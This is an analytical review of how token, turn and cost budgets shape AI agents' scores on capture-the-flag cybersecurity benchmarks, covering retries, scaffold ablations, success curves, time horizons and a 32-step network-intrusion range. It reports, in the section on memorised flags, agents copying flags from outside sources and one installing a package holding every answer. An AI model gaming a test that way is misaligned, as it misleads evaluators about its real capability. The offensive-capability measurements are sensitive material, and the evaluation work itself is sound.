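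The last argument for a fixed cap is that efficiency is part of skill. If one locksmith opens a door in two minutes and another needs all day, most people would call the first more skilled. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* similarly concludes that success depends less on the amount of interaction than on the quality of reasoning within the budget. *CTFExplorer* (2026), which tests agents on web challenges, reports that extra budget can go to waste because an agent whose reasoning breaks down tends to spend more or start additional agents without properly revising its mistaken ideas.

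Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the best agents lacked reasoning and security insight rather than the ability to carry out commands. They cited tests by the UK and US institutes, in which agents with 100 turns and a different scaffold solved a Cybench challenge that took the fastest human team 75 minutes. The hardest challenge solved in their own tests had taken humans 11 minutes. But in both sets of tests, agents failed the challenges that take human experts several hours. Newer models have solved challenges that hard, and GPT-5.5 solved more than 90% of Cybench in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. The 2024 finding therefore shows that budget was not the only obstacle for the earlier models, but it doesn't show that budget matters little now.

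Even when every model has the same cap, five turns favour models that commit to an answer early over those that explore first. Kolibri-1, an open model that scored 5.3% in Mayoral-Vilches's test, had given no answer on 117 of the 171 subtasks when its five turns ran out. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 29.2%, and Alias Robotics' own largest model scored 56.1%. The company designed the protocol under which its own product came first. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a cap of 50 turns might produce a different order, as it would for the invented agents A and B.

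### What a given sum buys

Kassianik and colleagues consider a company that pays to run agents in its security operations centre, the team that watches its network for attacks. Every search and reasoning step costs money. They call measurements of peak ability "useful but incomplete" because a manager needs to know how many cases an agent can handle at a price the team can afford. They therefore describe results as operating points, each of which specifies the model, the kind of task, the cost limit, the tools and the scoring rule.

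Measuring cost in dollars makes it possible to compare a cheap model that works for a long time with an expensive one that finishes quickly. A token cap counts a token from agent A the same as one from agent B, although agent A's token costs four times as much. Turn caps reflect what the user pays even less closely.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, had already made a more general argument for controlling costs. If a test shows whether an answer is right, a developer can raise the score by trying again, and there seems to be no limit to the gains. AlphaCode, a program-writing system, went from close to 0% on its first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. On a leaderboard that ignores cost, the developer who spends the most therefore has an advantage.

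To show that this had already misled researchers, the group re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. They compared the agents with some very simple strategies:

- Retry: run the same model up to five times, until the program passes the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but increase the randomness of the model's output with each try.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to more expensive ones after each failure.

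Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. One of those agents, LATS, cost more than 50 times as much as warming. Developers had credited their agents' success to planning, reflection and debugging, but had not checked whether plain retries would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about finding good designs. They add that the elaborate methods might still help on problems harder than HumanEval's. CTF challenges may be such problems, since they require many dependent steps.

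Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for developers choosing a model for a product, who need the actual price. Proxies such as parameter counts can mislead them. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's maker showed the two as about equally costly because it counted only the parameters active for each token. For scientists comparing models, dollars are a poor unit because prices fall over time and large companies can charge less. The group suggests that evaluators publish input and output token counts as well as dollar figures, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

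Researchers can also use the cost approach to answer the lower-bound camp's question about attackers, because criminals have budgets too, and a rational one stops when the next run costs more than it is likely to earn. McFadyen and colleagues make the related argument that both ends of the success curve matter. Results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, and those at small budgets how many people could do it.

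But the dollar figures in CTF tests leave out many costs. Kassianik and colleagues count only the price of model calls on Cybench. They treat the agent's command-line tools as free and exclude computing infrastructure and human reviewers' time. An attacker who runs an open model on rented or stolen hardware would face different costs. A captured flag also has no market value, so a CTF score can't show whether a success would be worth what it cost.

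### Where the readings part

The disagreement matters most if budget has had a large effect on scores. If larger budgets explain most of the rise in CTF scores since 2023, the early tests understated the early models, and a chart that mixes old and new tests exaggerates how much the models have improved. Turtayev and colleagues lean toward the view that the early models already had much of the ability. But they changed several settings at once, and an evaluator has to change one at a time to isolate the effect of the budget.

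A second dispute is whether agents keep solving more challenges as their budget grows. If they solve nearly everything they can within the first million tokens, a score obtained under a modest cap is close to their maximum, and the choice between readings hardly matters. AISI and Irregular accept that this was roughly true of many older models, which lost track of their progress and failed to recover from errors. They argue that it has not been true of frontier models since November 2025.

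The number of runs that hit the cap doesn't show whether a larger budget would raise the score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that usually hit its token limit when it failed a Cybench task, yet gained almost nothing when the limit doubled. *CTFusion* (2026) lists an exhausted budget among the most common reasons for failure in its tests of CTF agents, but that alone doesn't show that a larger budget would have helped them.

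The camps also disagree about retries. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, while Wei and colleagues treat it as a source of danger. Benedikt Stroebl is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible. A higher score from retries doesn't show that anyone has built a better agent, but an attacker who succeeds on a retry has still broken in. The camps disagree, too, about whether ten short attempts are equivalent to one long one. A long run keeps what the agent has learned, including its mistaken assumptions, while a fresh start discards both.

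The best unit for a cap depends on what the evaluator wants to hold constant. Tokens suit comparisons over several years because price changes don't affect them, although newer models may use them differently. Dollars suit someone choosing between models today. For an attack on a live network, the number of actions may matter more than either, since each action gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

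The three camps therefore disagree about what evaluators should publish. Wei and colleagues want a score with evidence that more attempts and turns would not raise it. Mayoral-Vilches publishes one number with a full list of the settings behind it, and Kassianik and colleagues publish results at several cost limits. McFadyen and colleagues ask for the whole success curve, so that a reader can find the score for any budget in the tested range. A curve with token counts and prices attached could serve all three camps, as the table for agents A and B does. It would not end the argument about affordability, because an evaluator has to pay for runs of 50 million tokens to extend the curve that far.

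## How much of the rise on InterCode-CTF came from a larger budget

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues announced that they had saturated InterCode-CTF, meaning they had scored too close to 100% for the benchmark to be of much further use. The best published score had risen from 40% to 95% in little more than a year. Their agent had 30 turns, three times the original limit, and five attempts at each task. Judging by their own figures, most of the rise came from causes other than this larger budget.

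The starting point is 2023, when a GPT-4 agent built by Yang and colleagues solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It solved 20 of the 33 tasks in general skills, the most basic category, but only 7 of 27 in reverse engineering, where the player works out what a program does, and 4 of 19 in cryptography. The team concluded that language models had basic security knowledge but could not yet carry out multi-step attacks.

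In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on the benchmark in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. It solved 24 of 81 tasks, according to Turtayev and colleagues. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) reports that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, narrowly beat Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reported that EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks, and they credited its interactive tools, such as a debugger that stays open between commands. In December, Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive tools.

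### The scores on a common set of tasks

These scores have three different denominators. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks. Twelve relied on internet resources that were no longer available, two required the agent to look at an image, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. If all 15 counted as failures, their score would be 81% instead of 95%.

The published totals don't show which of the 15 dropped tasks the older agents had solved, but they do limit how many it could have been. Four of the dropped tasks were in general skills, four in cryptography, three in forensics, three in binary exploitation and one in reverse engineering. GPT-4 had solved nothing in binary exploitation, so at most 12 of its 40 successes were on dropped tasks, and it solved between 28 and 40 of the remaining 85. Without a category breakdown for EnIGMA, we can only say that up to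 15 of its 72 successes were on dropped tasks.

Google DeepMind dropped the same 15 tasks and several more. Turtayev and colleagues name seven of the additional tasks, which would leave 78, but they give the total as 81. Either way, Gemini's 24 successes all fall within the 85 tasks that remain when only the shared 15 are dropped, and it could have solved at most seven more of those 85.

| Agent | Published score | Possible score on the 85 tasks |
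|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 40 of 100 | 28 to 40 (33% to 47%) |
| Gemini 1.0, 2024 | 24 of 81 | 24 to 31 (28% to 36%) |
| EnIGMA, 2024 | 72 of 100 | 57 to 72 (67% to 85%) |
| Palisade, one attempt | 76 of 85 | 76 (89%) |
| Palisade, best of five | 81 of 85 | 81 (95%) |

The gap between the earliest agents and Palisade's remains large after this correction. Palisade's lead over EnIGMA is much less certain. It could be as small as nine tasks, or four with a single attempt.

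Evaluators also disagree about which tasks are broken. Wei and colleagues list Task 1, the disk-image puzzle, as lacking essential files, but Turtayev and colleagues' agent solved it with fls and icat. Tasks 5 and 90 are identical, and Turtayev and colleagues counted both to stay consistent with earlier work.

### How Palisade's agent worked

The final agent, ReAct&Plan, followed the ReAct pattern, in which GPT-4o wrote a thought and then a command on each of up to 30 turns. Before turn 12, a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan. Runs that had already found the flag ended before this step, so only the harder tasks used the plan. The agent got up to five attempts at each task.

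The team also turned on structured output, an OpenAI feature that makes a model's response follow a fixed format, which helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags correctly. They switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and installed the tools and Python packages that the model had tried to use.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) examined logs from InterCode-CTF and found that many runs had failed because the agent lacked packages such as cryptography and gmpy2 and couldn't install them. On a task called Mini RSA, the agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number, but it ran out of time trying to do the calculation itself when it could have looked up the factors in an online database. Palisade's installation included cryptography, gmpy2 and a program for querying such a database.

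Little of this was new, since *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the software underlying the benchmark, had already reported tests of ReAct and Plan & Solve on ordinary command-line and database tasks. In Plan & Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. Palisade's version of it solved 56 of 85 tasks in one attempt, compared with 71 for plain ReAct.

The team also tried Tree of Thoughts, which uses much more computation. At each step the agent proposed five commands, and the scaffold ran each one in a fresh copy of the environment after replaying all the earlier commands. An evaluator then kept the two most promising results. This agent solved 62 tasks, nine fewer than ReAct, so using more computation on each step didn't guarantee a better score.

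### What the extra attempts added

The clearest evidence on budget comes from repeated attempts. Turtayev and colleagues gave the original agent design ten attempts and two of their own designs five. The last column below gives the share of first-attempt failures that each design solved on a later attempt.

| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved in several | Gain | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
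| GPT-4, original design | 40 | 53 (ten attempts) | 13 | 29% |
| GPT-4o, original design | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) | 17 | 29% |
| ReAct | 71 | 76 (five attempts) | 5 | 36% |
| ReAct&Plan | 76 | 81 (five attempts) | 5 | 56% |

Retries helped every agent. One explanation comes from Phuong and colleagues, who had noticed that the right action was often among a model's candidates but not ranked first. An agent that picks a worse action on one run may therefore pick the right one on the next.

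The better agents gained less from retries, but they also had fewer failures left to recover. ReAct&Plan failed only nine tasks on its first attempt, and retries recovered five of them. The numbers are too small to show that retries work better with a better agent, but there is no sign that they work worse.

### The same model with the same number of turns

With GPT-4o, changing the rest of the design raised the score more than allowing extra attempts did. In the original design, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with ten turns and one attempt, and allowing ten attempts added 17. The first ReAct agent, also running on GPT-4o with ten turns and one attempt, solved 71 tasks, 45 more than the original design.

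From there, the longer runs and the plan from o1-preview raised the score from 71 to 76, and allowing five attempts raised it to 81. In this order, retries account for 5 of the 55 tasks gained. If the team had added retries first, they would have accounted for as many as 17, because some tasks could be solved by either a better design or another try, and those tasks are credited to whichever change was made first.

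The 45-task jump was not entirely free of budget, however, if the budget is measured in tokens. The original design showed the model at most five old outputs of 500 characters each, while the new one kept every output up to 3,500 characters. Over ten turns, the model could therefore reread up to

500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 17,500 characters

of old output in the original design, and

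3,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9) = 157,500 characters

in the new one, nine times as much. Writing out a thought on every turn also takes tokens. Some of the jump may come from the longer memory, which an evaluator with a tight token cap would have had to forgo. Turtayev and colleagues changed the memory, the tools, the output format and the prompting before they published a ReAct score, so nobody can divide the 45 tasks among them.

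### The ablation

The team tested some components separately in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time. They started from the best agent, which had solved 81 tasks, and always allowed five attempts.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
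| 10 turns in place of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | 3 |
| 10-second limit on commands in place of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| Plan from GPT-4o in place of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

Cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced the number of solved tasks by four, half the drop from removing structured output. The effect of the turns alone may be even smaller, because the plan came just before turn 12. Unless the team moved the plan earlier for this test, an agent that stopped after ten turns would never have received it. In that case, the 10-turn agent should be compared with the agent that had 30 turns and no plan, which solved 78 tasks, a difference of one task.

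The small losses could also be chance. Suppose a change makes no real difference, so any task whose result flips is equally likely to flip either way. The probability that four flips all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)^4, or one in eight. For eight flips it is one in 128, and for ten it is one in 512. These figures are the most favourable to a real effect, because they assume the changed agent solved nothing the original had missed. Only the losses from using the smaller model and from removing structured output are clearly distinguishable from chance.

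Keeping five attempts throughout also hides some of the damage. Suppose the best agent always solves a certain task, but without structured output it gets the format wrong in half its runs. Its chance of success drops to 50% in a single attempt but is still 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, over five, so the ablation would show almost no loss. Extra attempts also help when turns are limited, because an agent with ten turns that takes a wrong path can start over four times. Cutting the limit from 30 turns to ten might well have lowered the score more if the agent had had only one attempt.

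For the same reason, the ablation alone can't show how much the attempts added to the best agent's score. That figure comes from the team's separate result for one attempt, in which the agent solved 76 tasks.

### How much the newer models mattered

Better models alone don't explain the rest of the rise, because a newer model didn't help until the scaffold suited it. The smaller model's loss of ten tasks suggests that the choice of model matters, but in the original design the newer GPT-4o solved 26 tasks and the older GPT-4 solved 40. This was probably because GPT-4o had more trouble with the format of commands and submissions, a problem that structured output later fixed.

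The strongest model, o1-preview, solved 49 tasks in the original design. GPT-4o-mini solved 71 in the final agent, with a plan from o1-preview and five attempts. The weaker model did far better with a good scaffold and more budget than the stronger one did without them. The published results do not include GPT-4 in the final agent, so it is unknown how close that 2023 model could have come to 95%.

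Petrov and Volkov, who both work at Palisade and helped write the earlier paper, later tried to compare results from a single model in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). They contrast the 92% scored when GPT-4o also wrote the plan with the original 40%, which they attribute to GPT-4o. However, Yang and colleagues had tested GPT-4. The gain is even larger when the model is held fixed. GPT-4o went from solving 26 of 85 tasks (31%) to 79 (93%) after five weeks of work on the agent. That gain includes the effect of extra turns and attempts, so it measures elicitation as a whole, meaning the effort to get a model to show what it can do.

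Larger budgets therefore explain a modest part of the saturation. Retries added between 5 and 17 solved tasks, and the extra turns in the new design added a few at most. The new scaffold added far more, although its longer memory used more tokens.

### Project Naptime as a precedent

Turtayev and colleagues modelled their work on Project Naptime, from Google's Project Zero (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). Naptime used CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark in which a model has to exploit memory errors in small programs. Meta had shown the model the source code and asked for an answer in a fixed format, with no chance to reason or test anything. Naptime gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt, along with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check of its answer.

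Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt 20 times per task, so their results separate retries from design more cleanly than Palisade's do. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
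| Advanced memory corruption, shortcut removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

The design accounted for most of the gain on buffer overflows, as it did on InterCode-CTF. Even the 20% from retries overstates their benefit, because all of those answers earned only partial credit. The model had found by chance an input whose length fell within the right four-byte range, and Glazunov and Brand expected this approach to level off at around 50%.

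The result was different for advanced memory corruption, where retries alone added 10 points and the new design alone added 4, but the two together added 44. An agent with a debugger can follow a different lead on each attempt, whereas a model without one tends to repeat itself. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a percentage of such a gain to the budget, because the larger budget and the better tools each added much less without the other.

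The table also corrects the figures that people usually quote for Naptime, 5% to 100% and 24% to 76%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% on advanced memory corruption in Meta's paper, so the 24% must belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand switched on a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled the score to 32%. They also found that some of the programs had an easy way to crash that Meta hadn't intended, and after they removed it, the final score was 55%.

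Turns mattered more here than on InterCode-CTF. With 20 attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60% at 16 steps per attempt and 76% at 32. Doubling the attempts to 40 instead raised the score to 68%, although either change raises the maximum total from 320 steps to 640. A model has to fetch the source code, write a script, run the program and report the result before it gets any credit, so a 16-step limit leaves few steps to recover from a mistake. On InterCode-CTF, the ten-turn cap stopped some agents before they could submit flags they had found. But ReAct&Plan solved many tasks in one or two turns, and raising its limit from ten turns to 30 increased the number of tasks it solved only from 77 to 81.

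### Whether the agent remembered the flags

A high score could also come from memory. picoCTF's puzzles are public, and the models may have seen the flags or complete solutions during training. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this because their scores were so far above earlier ones. In one run, an agent working on Task 16 used a web address from Task 54, which it had presumably seen in training, and returned Task 54's flag.

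In the team's check, an agent gave the right answers to nine tasks without solving them. Two of these, Tasks 5 and 90, are identical, so it had answered only eight different puzzles. Leaving out all nine tasks would hardly change the headline result, because the best agent would still have solved at least 72 of the other 76, or 95%.

The check does not rule out other kinds of memory. A model that fails to recite a flag on request may still remember the trick that solves the puzzle, and a run that relied on that memory would look as if the model had worked out the solution itself. Turtayev and colleagues thought that the training data for GPT models probably included part of the benchmark, which might explain why those models started out ahead of Gemini. Memory is less likely to explain GPT-4o's jump from 26 to 71 tasks, because the model did not change. Still, a better scaffold could help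 a model use what it remembers, and each new attempt gives it another chance to do so.

Agents with internet access can look up flags instead of recalling them. When *CTFusion* added web search to an agent on NYU CTF Bench, the agent's score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 63 cases of agents copying a flag from an outside source and eight of agents following a published solution. One agent installed a Python package that contained the flags for the whole benchmark. Nothing in Palisade's paper suggests that its agents looked up answers, but a test of whether a model can recall flags wouldn't detect it.

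*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of complete runs to trace each flag to its source. The study tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a limit of $3 per attempt. On InterCode-CTF, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of runs, but only 64% of those flags came after a demonstrated attack.

That third of the successes could still be legitimate. On some simple tasks, an agent can just read the flag in a file, so the run may contain no attack to find. Models also seem to have rarely recalled flags from memory. Across all four benchmarks in the study, 127 flags first appeared in a model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of them and remembered nine. Still, an agent can score 95% on InterCode-CTF without showing much ability to break into anything.

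### The same agent in harder competitions

ReAct&Plan was less successful in other contests. Petrov and Volkov entered it in two competitions in March 2025. In the first, it solved 14 of 20 cryptography and reverse engineering challenges. Four other agents each solved 19, including Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, which Palisade had simply prompted to play CTFs.

In the second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, ReAct&Plan solved 2 of 62 challenges. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. More turns or attempts could not have made up for the missing connection to the target, so a larger budget would not have raised ReAct&Plan's score on most of these challenges. The best AI entry solved 20 and came from the developers of an agent called CAI, who had spent about 500 hours on their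 scaffold.

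## Whether larger token budgets keep adding solved challenges

Palisade's best agent had little need for longer runs on InterCode-CTF because many of the tasks were easy. Harder tasks are a better test of whether a larger budget helps. Most of the evidence on them comes from AISI, which has given recent models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private challenges, 20 times the cap it uses to track trends.

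### The first long runs

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported long runs, each on part of its own private task set. They tested some models from November 2025 and some older ones. AISI stopped each run at 50 million tokens, and Irregular stopped each at 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

Solve rates rose with the budget for both groups of models, and the newer group gained more. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, none of the models tested succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

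AISI's solve rate went up by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If S(B) is the solve rate at budget B, then

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + g × log₂(B/B₀),

where B₀ is a smaller budget in the tested range and g is the gain per doubling. Raising the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens adds g, and so does raising it from 25 to 50 million, although that allows ten times as many extra tokens. Each further success therefore tends to cost more than the last. The pattern also has to break down at some point, because no solve rate can exceed 100%.

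A single long run was fairly cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Repetition makes such a study expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model. AISI and Irregular also tracked how the cost per success changes with the budget, to help decide where to set the cap.

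### Ten models on 71 challenges

Three months later, McFadyen and colleagues published success curves for ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. The oldest model was OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and the newest was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each task five times, for 355 runs per model, with a cap of 50 million tokens. The runs came from AISI's earlier work, and the paper lists the March study among its sources, so it is a closer analysis of overlapping data rather than an independent confirmation.

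All ten models were still gaining at the cap, according to the paper's test for a plateau. The test measures how steeply a curve is rising at its end:

g_cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the solve rate in per cent. The top line is the gain over the last doubling, here from 25 to 50 million tokens. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, converts that into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same pace. If the result is below 1 percentage point, the curve counts as having levelled off.

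A model needs very little late progress to count as still gaining. One run out of 355 is 0.28 percentage points. A model with one success between 25 and 50 million tokens would score 0.9 and count as having levelled off, but a second success would raise its score to 1.9, enough to count as still gaining. So the finding that all ten models were still gaining shows only that each had at least two late successes.

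The differences between models are stronger evidence. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's solve rate rose per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which the rate first passed 5%. Newer models gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain (1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly). The solve rate at 50 million tokens followed release date just as closely. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* adds that the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens, but gives no figures.

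### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more consistently, or needs fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency, and estimate each separately.

In the paper, a task counts as within a model's reach if at least two of five runs succeed, which excludes most lucky results. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run has a 41% chance of solving a task at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of solving it twice or more. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a CTF task of average difficulty, converted from the paper's regression coefficients.

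| Component | Measure | Change from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | chance that a task is within the model's reach | up 49 percentage points |
| Reliability | share of runs that succeed, on tasks within reach | up 22 percentage points |
| Efficiency | output tokens per success, on tasks within reach | down 75% |

The gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress across all the benchmarks in their study came mainly from reach and reliability and less from efficiency. That conclusion fits CTF tasks less well than the others, because tokens per success fell more on CTF tasks than on any other benchmark. Some of the drop may be because different models solved different tasks. But on the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, the newest model still used about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest.

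Because of these savings, a fixed cap does not always put newer models at a disadvantage. On a task that both an old and a new model can solve, the new one usually needs less of the budget, so the cap restricts it less. The cap hides more of the new model's ability on hard tasks that the old one couldn't solve at any tested budget. Those tasks tend to need the most tokens, so a low cap makes both models look equally unable to solve them.

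Although newer models do better on average, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Why longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI proposes an explanation for the steady gains, which is that the number of tokens a task requires depends on how long it would take a skilled human. It looked at 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. For each task, it took the successful run that had used the fewest tokens, whichever model had made it, and compared that number with the human time. The relationship was roughly a power law:

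fewest tokens = c × (human time)^a,

where c is a constant and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a human twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

Under the same formula, the longest task that a budget B can reach is (B/c)^(1/a). Doubling the budget therefore reaches tasks twice as long if the exponent a is 1, or 2.7 times as long if it is 0.7. If a test has equal numbers of tasks lasting one to two hours, two to four hours, and four to eight hours, each doubling brings a similar number of new tasks within reach, which would produce the steady gains that AISI observed. A cap would also put the longest tasks out of reach first and leave the short ones unaffected.

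AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task to rule out a simpler explanation, that agents merely waste more tokens on long tasks. If waste were the whole explanation, at least one efficient run should have solved each long task with few tokens. This method has two biases that work in opposite directions. Short tasks have more successful runs, so their lowest token count is more likely to be unusually low, which makes the trend look steeper than it is. Tasks that no agent solved have no data point, and some of them probably need more tokens than any run was allowed, which makes the trend look flatter.

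AISI also gives rough figures for the tokens an agent needs, but they are hard to reconcile with its exponents. The middle columns below show the power law's predictions, assuming a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens.

| Human time | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | AISI's rough figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 5,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 | millions |
| 40-hour week | 1.2 million | 12 million | billions |

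The exponent would have to be about 1.6 for token use to rise from 5,000 for a one-minute task to a billion for one that takes a working week. The rough figures may describe typical runs, where token use could grow faster with task length than it does in the runs that use the fewest tokens, but AISI does not say so. AISI promised a paper with the details in its post but had not announced one on its blog by October 2026.

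Other studies also disagree about how strongly token use rises with task difficulty. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a problem, in human time, models can solve without writing out their reasoning. It compared these time horizons with a similar measure in reasoning tokens and found that a tenfold increase in human time went with about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a weak relationship on coding tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.32 between expert-rated difficulty and tokens used. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

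The coding result doesn't refute AISI's, because it counts all the tokens agents used, including wasted ones, rather than the fewest they could have used. Its tasks also cover a narrower range of lengths, which makes any trend harder to see. But it shows that the time a person takes on a particular task is a poor guide to the token budget an agent needs for it.

AISI acknowledges that the minimum is also likely to fall as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved more challenges, and its successful runs were much cheaper at the same assumed price per token. Most of the medium and hard challenges still went unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier.

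### How the budget changes time horizons

A token cap that cuts off long tasks should also shorten a model's measured time horizon. AISI found that the length of task one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

These increases are smaller than the power law alone would predict. A budget 20 times as large should reach tasks 20 times as long with an exponent of 1, or about 72 times as long with an exponent of 0.7, but the actual horizons grew six- or sevenfold. So either models also fail on long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens, or the tokens they need for reliable success grow faster with task length than the minimum does.

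A larger token budget also makes progress appear faster. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newer models gained more from the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap. If that rate applied to the same models, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth in a year instead of sixfold.

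The 14-hour estimate is much less reliable than the 4-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes a human expert about 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything tested. In May, AISI had called horizons "impossible to calculate" without the lower cap. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, which discourages extreme answers. This probably explains how AISI could obtain a finite number, but it also makes the number depend partly on the penalty.

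There is little data on the longest tasks at either budget, since only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few human experts on them. Across the suite, AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high for the long tasks, the horizons are also too high.

The six long tasks also directly test whether a cap removes the longest tasks first. Within 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, so the cap removed at most one of the longest tasks for either model. This is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only about 2 hours for the best models at the same cap. However, AISI doesn't name the model behind that estimate, and failures on shorter tasks could also have lowered it.

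The horizons at lower budgets are also uncertain because AISI calculated them by applying the caps to finished runs. The results at 2.5 million tokens therefore come from agents that had far more available. METR (2026) recommends telling agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes. If an agent would use fewer tokens under a tight budget, its horizon at 2.5 million tokens should be longer than AISI's estimate, and the gap between its horizons at the two budgets should be smaller.

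### The Last Ones

AISI's clearest example of a task that requires a large budget is The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges. The agent has to explore about 20 machines, steal passwords, move between parts of the network and finally take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3. According to AISI's July post, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

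That minimum rests on a small number of completed runs, so a better or luckier agent might need fewer tokens. But it is far above what the long CTF tasks required. Mythos Preview solved a 12-hour CTF task within 2.5 million tokens, and The Last Ones took at least 12 times as many, although it takes a human less than twice as long. The power law with an exponent of 1 would predict only 1.7 times as many tokens. Human time therefore doesn't capture everything that makes agents use so many tokens on the range, such as the need to keep track of many machines at once.

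More tokens did not help every model equally. McFadyen and colleagues applied their plateau test to five models on this range, and three were still gaining at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but at a high number of steps. AISI had found that the earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens.

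In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled with most of its budget left. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

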